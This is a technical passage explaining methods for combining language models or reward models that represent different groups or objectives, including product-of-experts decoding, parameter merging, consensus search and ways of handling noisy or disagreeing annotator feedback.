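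Equal weights were less dependable. In a separate test, the researchers gave one language model 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as an average viewer would, and compared its scores with real viewers' average ratings. The simple average of the 100 sets of scores was further from the real ratings than the best single set. A weighted average, using learned weights that summed to one, had a squared error about 71% lower than the best set's. Collina and colleagues call their experiments simple and stylised. The survey test also fitted weights to one person at a time, so it doesn't show how well a single set of weights would serve a whole group.

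## Multiplying the output distributions of several models

In the speed-limit example, averaging left "keep it" at 10%, even though it was the one answer that both drivers and residents might have accepted. Multiplying the models' probabilities favours answers like this, which every group's model gives fairly often. The rule is

p(y|x) = p₁(y|x)^w₁ × p₂(y|x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(y|x)^wₙ / Z(x),

where the group weights again sum to one and Z(x) again rescales the probabilities. Statisticians call the result a weighted geometric mean, or a logarithmic opinion pool.

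Suppose two groups of equal size each have a favourite answer that the other rarely gives, and both have the same second choice, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's model | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Group 2's model | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Averaging | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Multiplying | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, A and B each score √(0.70 × 0.05) = 0.187, and C scores √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. Dividing each score by their total, 0.624, gives the last row. C, the compromise, ranks first under multiplying but last under averaging.

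Software usually multiplies the distributions by taking a weighted sum of the models' logits, which are their raw scores for each token, and converting the totals into probabilities as usual. This works because a model's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant. Raising probabilities to powers and multiplying them is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of their logarithms, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 removes the constants.

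Multiplying and averaging also avoid different errors. The product minimises the weighted sum of KL(p ‖ pᵢ), while averaging minimises the same sum with the two distributions swapped. KL(p ‖ pᵢ) is large when p often gives an answer that model i almost never gives. Chan and colleagues therefore describe multiplying as consensus-seeking. They place both rules in one family, at the far end of which is a rule that scores each answer by its lowest probability under any model. In the example above, that rule gives C a probability of 0.71.

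### Vetoes

If one model gives an answer a probability of zero, the product is zero, however high the other models' probabilities are. In the speed-limit example, the drivers' model never answers "lower it" and the residents' model never answers "raise it". Multiplying therefore rules out both answers and leaves "keep it" with a probability of 100%.

A near-zero probability works almost like a veto, but its exact size matters. If each model gives the other side's favourite a probability of 0.001, taken from its own favourite, "keep it" drops to 63%, and at 0.01 it drops to 35%. In a poll of 2,500 people, a share of 0.001 is two or three respondents, so the result can depend on numbers that ordinary surveys don't measure well.

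Giving a group a small weight reduces the effect of a near-zero probability, but a probability of exactly zero still rules the answer out. If a group with a weight of 0.05 gives an answer a probability of one in a million, that probability only halves the answer's score.

Letting one source veto an outcome makes sense when the sources are experts with evidence. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden imagine one expert who gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another who gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Each expert seems to have strong evidence against a different outcome. Multiplying gives the third outcome 94.6%, while averaging leaves it at about 50%. The higher figure is more sensible if both experts' probabilities are accurate.

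When a model of a group's opinions assigns an answer a probability of 0.04%, this means only that almost nobody in the group gives that answer. The group may find the answer intolerable or may never have thought of it, and multiplying the distributions treats both cases the same way.

### What multiplying gives up

Multiplying doesn't reproduce the distribution of opinions in a population. In the example with A, B and C, a quarter of each group chooses C, so a quarter of the population does, but multiplying gives C 40% of the time. A developer who wants distributional pluralism should average the models' distributions instead.

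Unlike averaging, multiplying can also change an answer's probability when the other answers are divided up differently. Suppose two models both give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5, so the product gives "yes" 0.5 too. Then the developer splits "no" into "not now" and "never". The first model gives these 0.45 and 0.05, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.45. Neither model has changed its probability of "yes", but the product now gives it 0.625 because the two groups disagree about which kind of "no" they mean.

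In return, multiplying avoids averaging's dependence on the order of updating. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the result is the same whether the sources update on a shared piece of evidence before or after their distributions are multiplied.

### The link to training on an average reward

Under the right conditions, multiplying the groups' models gives exactly the model that a developer would get by training on the groups' average reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that each of a broad class of training penalties has its own combination rule that does this. For the usual penalty, the KL divergence, the rule is multiplying, and the proof is short. By the closed-form solution in the first section, group i's tuned model is

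πᵢ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(rᵢ(x, y) / β) / Zᵢ(x).

Raise each model to the power of its group weight and multiply them all together. The reference model appears with a total power of w₁ + … + wₙ, which is one. The exponents add up, and the Zᵢ(x) terms don't depend on the reply, so rescaling removes them. What remains is

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β) / Z(x).

This is the solution of the same training objective, with the weighted average reward in place of a single group's reward.

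The earlier example with three groups and three summary lengths can serve as a check. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes all three lengths equally often, the tuned models and their combinations are as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's model | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Group B's model | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Group C's model | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Averaging | 38.8% | 22.3% | 38.8% |
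| Multiplying | 36.8% | 26.4% | 36.8% |

The average rewards were 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1.00 for medium ones, and training on these averages with β = 1 gives exactly the last row. DPO on the pooled, anonymous comparisons wrongly ranked medium summaries first. Tuning a model for each group and multiplying the models' output distributions avoids that error, provided the members of each group have similar enough preferences for a single reward function to describe them.

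The example also shows that multiplying doesn't always favour the compromise. Medium summaries come last because two groups care so much about length that the extremes have a higher average reward.

The match with average-reward training requires all of the following:

- All the models start from the same reference model.
- Developers train them with the same β. If the nurses' model has a β of 0.1 and the managers' model has 0.2, the nurses' rewards count for twice as much as the group weights suggest.
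- The training penalty is the KL divergence used here. Other penalties need different combination rules, and for some, including total variation distance, Shi and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the reference and tuned models can always work.
- Each model is the exact solution of its training objective.
- The group weights sum to one.
- The software multiplies the probabilities of whole replies.

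Real training only approximates the exact solution, but Shi and colleagues prove a limit on how much error this causes in the combined model. Suppose each model's probability for every reply is within about 10% of the ideal, and the reference model's divergence from the tuned and ideal models is at most 0.5. Then the combined model's divergence from the ideal combination is at most 0.33. If the reference model's divergences can reach 3, the limit rises to about 4, which guarantees very little.

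Multiplying also passes the test that MaxMin failed. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes nothing, because the addition disappears into Zᵢ(x).

The result is less meaningful for models trained on survey answers. Shi and colleagues extend their method to ordinary fine-tuning by assuming that such training implicitly maximises some reward. For a model that has learned a group's answer shares, this reward measures how much more common an answer is in the group than in the reference model's output, not how much people would gain from the answer.

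### Why multiplying token by token is only an approximation

A chatbot has far too many possible replies for software to multiply the models' probabilities for each one and rescale the results. Most systems instead multiply the models' next-token probabilities, pick a token and repeat. This generally gives a different distribution over replies than multiplying the probabilities of whole replies would.

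The split "no" example shows why. Suppose the possible replies are "Yes", "No, not now" and "No, never", with the same probabilities as before. Both models give the first word "No" a probability of 0.5, so multiplying token by token produces "Yes" half the time, while multiplying whole replies produces it 62.5% of the time. The token-by-token method starts with "No" too often because it chooses the first word without accounting for the models' disagreement about what comes next.

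The correct probability of a next token t is proportional to

p₁(t)^w₁ × … × pₙ(t)^wₙ × A(t),

where A(t) measures how far the models agree about the rest of the reply. To calculate it, multiply the models' weighted probabilities for each possible continuation after t, and add up the results. A(t) is 1 if the models would continue identically, and lower otherwise. It is 1 after "Yes" and 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after "No". The probability of "Yes" is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625. For a long reply, there are too many continuations to calculate A(t) exactly.

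Chan and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-2, an early language model. They combined its output distributions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to find physicists who also write. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to vague endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The researchers then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a favourite physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-string product, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

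To correct the error, they use a technique called sequential Monte Carlo, which works on several drafts at once.

1. The software starts, for example, ten drafts, all with the same weight.
2. It extends each draft by a token drawn from the token-by-token product.
3. It multiplies the draft's weight by the sum of the products for all possible next tokens, before rescaling. This sum is close to 1 where the models agree and lower where they don't.
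4. When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of drafts from the old ones, copying those with high weights and dropping many with low weights.

In the yes-or-no example, about half of the drafts begin with "No", and their weights drop to 0.6 at the next step. The "Yes" drafts then have 62.5% of the total weight, which is the correct share. As the number of drafts increases, the method converges on the true product.

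Chan and colleagues tested this method on tasks with correct answers by combining two differently worded prompts for one model. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with ten drafts.

| Task | Better prompt alone | Averaging | Multiplying | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1% | 37.5% | 41.2% | 43.2% |
| Writing database queries | 36.9% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
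| Writing structured data | 86.1% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics | 73.6% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 76.5% |
| Multiple-choice exams | 58.3% | 49.7% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

Across three models and five tasks, multiplying always did at least as well as averaging, but it didn't always beat the better prompt alone. On school mathematics, Qwen 2.5 scored 84.8% with its better prompt and 77.2% with the product. The researchers suggest that multiplying helps most when both prompts have a moderate chance of success on the same question, because it concentrates probability on answers the two prompts share.

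When Phi-4 sorted words, token-by-token multiplying scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt alone. The corrected version scored 28.5%, although the margins of error of the two multiplying methods overlap slightly. Generating ten drafts took roughly twice as long as token-by-token multiplying when both distributions came from one model. Combining two models with different vocabularies took one to three minutes per answer, because the software had to work byte by byte. The experiments included no open-ended writing, so they don't show whether the correction improves replies for groups that disagree.

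### Multi-Objective Decoding

Shi and colleagues turned their result into a method called Multi-Objective Decoding. A developer tunes one model for each objective. To generate each token, the software adds up the models' weighted logits and picks the token with the highest total. Users can change the weights at any time without retraining. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations, so a developer who trained a model on each weighted average of the rewards would need 66 training runs instead of three.

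The objectives in these experiments were qualities of a reply, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, rather than the preferences of different groups of people. The mathematics is the same for groups, but the task may be harder, because nearly everyone values both helpfulness and harmlessness to some degree, while two political groups may want opposite replies.

One experiment used three copies of Llama 2 7B, one tuned for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. With equal weights, the combined system's average reward was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for a method that merges the models' parameters. The paper reports this as a 12.8% improvement, but the percentage depends on the zero point of the reward score, which is arbitrary. If every score were higher by 1, the same gap would be an improvement of less than 4%.

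| Equal weights | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Parameter merging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The higher average came with a much lower score for helpfulness. If each objective represented a group, the helpfulness group would have reason to prefer merging. Merging also had the higher weighted average at three of the ten mixed weightings tested, and all three gave helpfulness the largest or joint-largest weight.

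Retraining on the average reward should, in theory, give the same result as multiplying. In practice, each method sometimes did better. Multi-Objective Decoding was generally better than retraining at balancing the quality of Reddit summaries against their faithfulness to the original, but retraining was better at balancing harmlessness with humour. A retraining method also did slightly better in a test with DPO models that balanced helpfulness with safety. Imperfect training can affect either method, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one token at a time may also reduce the quality of their system's replies.

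They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. These models didn't share a reference model, so the proof doesn't apply. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and also did better on reasoning. With equal weights, it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone. When the proof doesn't apply, a developer has to find good weights by testing.

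The weights can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4, and the system produced far more harmful replies than the helpfulness model did alone. Anyone who can set the weights could similarly give a group's model a negative weight, which would push replies away from what that group prefers.

### Merging parameters instead

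Running several models for every token is expensive. Parameter merging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into one model,

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ,

where θᵢ stands for all the parameters of group i's model. The best-known version is called Rewarded Soups. Once merged, the model costs no more to run than a single one. The original models need the same architecture and the same starting point, or their parameters won't correspond to each other.

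Shi and colleagues prove that merging can miss the best model however the developer weights the models being merged. Their counterexample is a two-layer network with three possible replies. Each of three objectives gives a reward of 1 to a different reply and 0 to the others. The model tuned for objective i has a single 1 in each layer, and the two 1s multiply to give reply i a logit of 1.

Suppose a developer wants weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best model then has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or those numbers plus any constant. Adding up the weighted logits produces these values. But merging scales down the parameters in both layers, so a merging weight of λ produces a logit of λ², and the intended weights produce logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9.

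| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, or multiplying | 23.0% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Merging with the same weights | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% |

Other merging weights don't solve the problem. To get the right gaps between the logits, the weights would have to be at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to more than one.

The difference in this example is small, and the proof shows only that such cases exist. When two models differ only in a final linear layer, merging and multiplying are equivalent. But the researchers also demonstrated the weakness of merging in a real model by reversing the signs of two sets of parameters in its last two layers. The reversals cancelled out, so the model's output stayed the same. Merging it with another model then worked noticeably worse, while multiplying was unaffected because it uses only the outputs.

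### Steering one model with several reward models

A developer can aim for the same combined model without tuning a language model for each group. The combined model's formula contains only the reference model and the groups' rewards, so software can use the rewards directly to choose between possible continuations.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, do this in a way that protects the worst-served objective. They first train a value function for each objective to predict the final reward of an unfinished reply. The reference model then generates 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each. The software finds the weights that make the objectives hardest to satisfy together, which shifts weight towards those doing badly, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value. Generation and selection repeat until the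 reply is finished.

On a dataset that tests helpfulness and harmlessness, this method achieved a higher worst-case reward than parameter merging or Multi-Objective Decoding. Reward-guided decoding with equal weights also beat both. When GPT-4o judged the replies by the lower of their two scores, the method beat the untuned model 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. A model fine-tuned on the method's replies won 57.9% of the time and generated replies about ten times faster.

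These objectives were again qualities, or values such as autonomy and compassion. If the method were applied to groups, Shirali and colleagues' objection to MaxMin would apply again, because the software finds the objective doing worst by comparing raw scores, which need a common scale and zero point.

Other recent methods aim to make this kind of steering more efficient or reliable. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) scores every token with a separate reward model for each objective, using weights chosen by the user. *UniARM* (2026) replaces the separate reward models with one that takes the user's mix of preferences as an input. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares candidates in pairs and proves that this limits the effect of errors in the rewards. If the candidate with the highest score is chosen instead, a single error can completely change the choice.

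These methods all depend on how well the reward models reflect the people they are meant to represent. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that existing reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting a reward model to judge on behalf of a particular group wasn't enough to fix this. A developer who wants to steer replies with group rewards will therefore probably have to collect feedback from each group.

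### Searching for a statement everyone can accept

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply similar ideas to individuals who disagree. They represent each participant by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B prompted with the participant's written opinion. A statement's score for a participant is the logarithm of the probability that this copy gives it. They look for the statement whose lowest score is as high as possible, instead of adding up the scores, which would be equivalent to multiplying the copies' probabilities with equal weights.

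The two aims can conflict. Suppose one statement has probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02 for two participants, and another has 0.08 for both. The products are 0.0080 and 0.0064, so multiplying favours the first statement. Blair and Larson's rule compares the lowest probabilities, 0.02 and 0.08, so it favours the second.

To find a good statement, another copy of the model reads all the opinions and proposes next tokens. Beam search, the more successful method, keeps the four unfinished statements that are best for their worst-off participant, extends each, and again keeps the best four. An alternative looks four tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Looking ahead helps because a later qualification may make a controversial phrase acceptable, whereas choosing one safe token at a time tends to produce vague statements.

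Blair and Larson tested the methods on three issues. For each statement, they measured perplexity (lower is better) under the model of the participant whose model assigned it the lowest probability.

| Method | Average perplexity for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 |
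| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that writes complete statements and then chooses between them with a voting procedure. The comparison favours the search methods, because they directly optimise the measure used to score the results. The original Habermas statements also came from a different language model, so Llama would probably assign a lower probability to their wording even if participants agreed with them.

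No participants rated the new statements. In a separate check, Blair and Larson used ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The model's scores matched the ratings better when it was given more of each person's opinion, but the correlation was fairly low even with the full text. A low score can also reflect the model's uncertainty rather than a participant's dissatisfaction. If someone's written opinion is vague, the model may spread its probability over many wordings and give every statement a low score, so the search will treat that person as the worst off. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as a starting point for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

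They also propose choosing a statement by lottery. The software sets each statement's probability to maximise the product of the participants' expected scores, which are now computed from probabilities instead of their logarithms. This guarantees that no coalition can do better with only its proportional share of the lottery. For example, if half of the participants controlled half of the probability and gave up the rest, they could not make one of their members better off than before without making another worse off.

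This kind of fairness can rule out a compromise answer. If the two groups in the example with A, B and C were two participants, the lottery would choose A or B, each half the time, and never C. Each participant's expected score would be 0.375, compared with 0.25 if C always won. Multiplying the output distributions makes C the most likely answer because it heavily penalises very low probabilities, whereas in the lottery a participant's good outcomes can make up for the bad ones.

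The lottery is also hard to compute, because the software has to list every statement it might choose. Blair and Larson shorten the list by choosing blocks of several tokens at a time, but they prove that this can exclude statements that everyone would have liked much better. Their test of the lottery's fairness used simulated participants and only 81 possible statements.

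## What each approach assumes about the reliability of feedback

Fine-tuning and output aggregation both start from people's conflicting judgments. When one rater prefers reply A and another prefers reply B, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. A developer who assumes a mistake will try to find the right answer and discard the wrong one, while a developer who assumes a difference in taste will try to keep both.

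Some disagreement is certainly error, because people also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In a study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and picked the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a reply only "slightly better", the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

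*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern in PRISM, a large collection of ratings of chatbot replies. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of their pairs of similar prompts. Some of those differences may be sensible, since the prompts in a pair weren't identical.

Other disagreement lasts because it comes from people's backgrounds and values. Xu and Jurgens describe work in which community members labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and other work in which people's moral values shaped what they found offensive. But they warn that demographic traits often explain little of the disagreement, so a developer can't assume that every difference between two groups' ratings reflects different values.

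### Looking for one true preference

The classic method for treating disagreement as error is Dawid–Skene, which two statisticians published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each annotator reports it with their own error rates. Nobody observes the true labels or the error rates, so the software estimates both together:

1. It guesses the true labels, for example by majority vote.
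2. It estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. It recalculates the probability of each possible true label, trusting accurate annotators more.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 calculates how likely each label is to be true. This probability is proportional to how common the label is overall, multiplied by each annotator's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label were true. For example, labels A and B are equally common, and three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. If the first annotator says A and the other two say B, A scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore 80% likely to be true, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

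This is sensible when annotators are answering factual questions, such as which bird is in a photo, but it goes wrong when they have different tastes. If seven of ten annotators share one taste, the other three have the opposite taste, and each follows their own taste 90% of the time, Dawid–Skene will typically treat the majority's taste as the truth and estimate that the other three are right only 10% of the time. Someone who is nearly always wrong is as informative as someone who is nearly always right, so the method then counts a minority vote for B as evidence for A. Real minorities agree with the majority about most things, which makes the effect milder, but their preferences still lose in the comparisons where the groups disagree.

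*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that, in data on whether text is safe, Dawid–Skene treated legitimate disagreement among annotators as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe". The paper concedes that someone who believes in a single true label would say the method was working as intended.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to preference training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), gives each comparison three possible true labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. RGPO estimates the labels and error rates as above, drops every comparison whose most likely label is a tie, and trains on the rest with a method such as DPO.

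RGPO also gives contested comparisons less weight in training. It calculates each weight from how evenly the annotators split, counting reliable annotators more. With equally reliable annotators and the researchers' main setting, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Both benchmarks measure how often a model's replies beat those of a version of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

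| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, every annotator counted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the least confident judgments | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without estimating reliability | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without consistency weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of RGPO's gain comes from estimating reliability. Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores and lowered four, all for the stronger base model, Qwen 2.5. The evidence about reliability is weaker for one of the datasets, HelpSteer2, because it doesn't identify the annotators. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, so the ratings attributed to "annotator 1" may come from many people.

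RGPO estimated that 29% of MultiPref's comparisons were ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. On HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%. Dropping these comparisons makes the training data cleaner, but they are also where people's preferences are most likely to conflict. Huang and colleagues write that the "true preference" is a statistical device and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but it has that effect in training because each comparison either gives the model one winner or is dropped. The benchmarks can't show this drawback, because they apply one standard of quality and don't include the dissenting annotators' opinions of the finished model. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiments, keeping every rating worked best.

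### Keeping the disagreement

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the opposite assumption. If 70% of annotators prefer reply a to reply b, they want a system that preserves the 70–30 split. Their system is a set of reward models with weights that sum to one. Each reward model votes for the reply it scores higher, and

predicted share for a = total weight of the reward models that score a above b.

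The set is pairwise calibrated if the predicted shares match the annotators' shares. The error is the average squared difference between the two.

A small set of reward models can approximate a population's preferences, just as a small poll can. If you pick k annotators at random and build a reward model that copies each one's preferences, the share that prefers one response over another has a variance of at most 1/(4k), however large the population. So some set of 25 reward models has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, and is typically off by no more than 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, unless P = NP.

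They therefore build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, not on majority labels. They then calculate where its predictions are too high or too low, train a second model on those errors, and reset all the weights to best fit the data. They train each later model on the errors that remain.

The researchers trained eight such models, all starting from Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets. They compared each set's error with the lowest error possible for a single reward model whose vote is all or nothing. Such a model predicts 100% or 0%, so its squared error on a 70–30 split is at least 0.09. Sets of two to four models had lower error than this limit on new prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

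That comparison is a weaker test than it sounds, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions don't have to be all or nothing. A reward gap of 0.85, for example, predicts a 70–30 split. But a language model trained on those rewards with a small β won't keep that split. A set of reward models avoids this problem, because a developer can tune one language model on each and sample among them, which is a form of averaging with weights learned from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues didn't tune the language models, but they checked that the reward models ranked the same replies differently.

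The reward models don't correspond to groups, though. The method has no data on who made which choice, and many different populations would produce the same shares. A reward model with a weight of 0.3 may combine one group's views on immigration with another's on religion.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the most extreme reward models without losing much calibration. This guarantee is of little use where people disagree most, because a reward model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible one does. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best possible reward model disagrees with at least 37% of votes, and an extreme one would have to disagree with more than 74%.

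Pairwise calibration assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference and reports it correctly, so it treats labelling errors as real disagreement. This is the reverse of Dawid–Skene's weakness. If everyone prefers reply A to reply B but one label in five is a mistake, the labels split 80–20, and a calibrated set of reward models gives a fifth of its weight to models that prefer B.

### What anonymous choices can't reveal

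Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the usual kind of data can't show a developer which assumption holds. In their model, each person prefers a, prefers b, or has no preference, and people with no preference are equally likely to pick either when the form makes them choose. Anonymous choices then reveal only the overall balance between a and b. A 50–50 split fits all the populations below.

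| Population | Two people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | Persistent disagreement | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a view but answers erratically | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Half always choose a, half always choose b | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Two camps, with some wavering | 50% | 10% | 0.8 | 0–20% |

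If raters make random errors, developers need cleaner data. If raters fall into two lasting camps, developers need separate models or a mixture. If raters are indifferent, either the question hardly matters or the raters need more context.

Asking each person twice, the remedy mentioned in the section on pooled training, also makes it possible to measure how much of the disagreement is lasting. Score a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1. Each person has an average score over many repetitions, and persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of those averages across people. It is 0 when everyone has the same average and 1 when the population consists of two equal camps that never waver. Saravanan and colleagues show that

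τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers).

The formula works because both kinds of disagreement include people's wavering, but only the first includes differences between people. In the last row of the table, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8.

However, repeating a question doesn't distinguish wavering from indifference. A value of 0.8 fits a population in which everyone has a favorite and picks it about 95% of the time. It also fits one in which 40% always choose a, 40% always choose b, and 20% don't care. Adding a "no preference" button separates these two cases, but a developer needs both the repeats and the button to measure wavering and indifference.

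Two people can't disagree more than half the time on average, so under the formula, a self-contradiction rate of 32%, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, limits persistent disagreement on those comparisons to 2 × (0.5 − 0.32) = 0.36. The 25% rate that Xu and Jurgens cite limits it to 0.5. The 32% rate comes from only ten people, but it suggests that a dataset can look evenly divided when much of the division comes from people answering inconsistently.

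Collecting repeat answers costs money. To estimate a τ of 0.8 to within about 0.1 on a single question, a developer would need roughly 150 people to answer it twice. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats only for a smaller calibration set, and they tested the idea only on simulated data. The method also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will look more decided than they are.

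### An unreliable source in each design

The effect of bad feedback depends on how the developer combines the groups. Random errors do limited damage to pooled training if the preferences are clear. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) flipped a growing share of labels before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy held up until the flip rate was high when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were far apart, but fell sooner when they were close together. In their theory for hard-to-separate data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. By that formula, training needs at least 4 times as many examples at a 25% flip rate as with no flipped labels, and at least 25 times as many at 40%.

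Im and Li also cite reports that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noise. Counting a label as noise assumes that the comparison has a correct answer, so some of these labels may reflect disagreement rather than mistakes.

Errors are more harmful when one group makes more of them than another. Under Bradley–Terry, a group whose reward for a is higher than for b by g chooses a with probability sigmoid(g). If a fraction e of its labels are flipped, the data show

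share choosing a = e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(g).

A reward model fitted to these data estimates the gap as log(share / (1 − share)), so the fitted gap shrinks as the share approaches one half.

| True reward gap | Fitted gap, 10% flipped | Fitted gap, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

Flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.10, however strong the group's preference is. Im and Li also consider noise in which people choose a with probability sigmoid(g/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty. The fitted gap is then exactly g/ω.

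Suppose two groups have equal size and weight. Group 1 prefers reply a by 2 and group 2 prefers reply b by 2, so a fair system would produce each reply half the time. But a quarter of group 2's labels are flipped, so its fitted gap is only 0.80. The reference model produces both replies equally often. The table shows how often each design produces reply a.

| Design | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
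| Pooled DPO | 59.5% | 97.9% |
| Separate models, averaged | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| Separate models, multiplied | 64.5% | 99.8% |

Group 2's noisier labels give it less influence in both pooled training, which combines the groups' choices, and multiplying, which combines their fitted rewards. A small β turns a slight disadvantage into a nearly total one. Even noisy labels show which reply a group prefers, so with averaging and a small β, each group's model almost always gives that group's favorite, and Group 2 keeps its half of the replies.

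Whether that is good depends on why the feedback is unreliable. If group 2's members have real preferences but answered a confusing form, averaging protects them. If they clicked at random to get paid, the group's fitted gap is zero, so multiplying gives a result that follows only group 1's preference, at half strength. Averaging still draws half the replies from group 2's model, which has learned nothing from its feedback. However, an error in one model's output can change the probability of any answer by at most that group's weight.

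Multiplying does not protect against a source that is consistently wrong. If a software bug swaps "preferred" and "rejected" in one group's data, the labels stay consistent and the fitted gap stays large. The group then has its full influence, but in the wrong direction, and can nearly veto the replies its members like.

A developer can't tell from the data how much to scale up a noisy group's rewards to correct the shrinkage, because the data determine only g/ω, the gap divided by the noise. A group with strong preferences that answers carelessly looks the same as a group with weak preferences that answers carefully. Repeating questions doesn't help, since both groups contradict themselves equally often. Adding a "no preference" option may help a little, because people who hardly care are more likely to choose it.

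Keeping the groups' models separate makes a fault easier to repair. A developer who finds one group's swapped labels can set that group's weight to zero immediately and retrain its adapter later. In a pooled model, the errors affect shared parameters, so the developer has to retrain the whole model.

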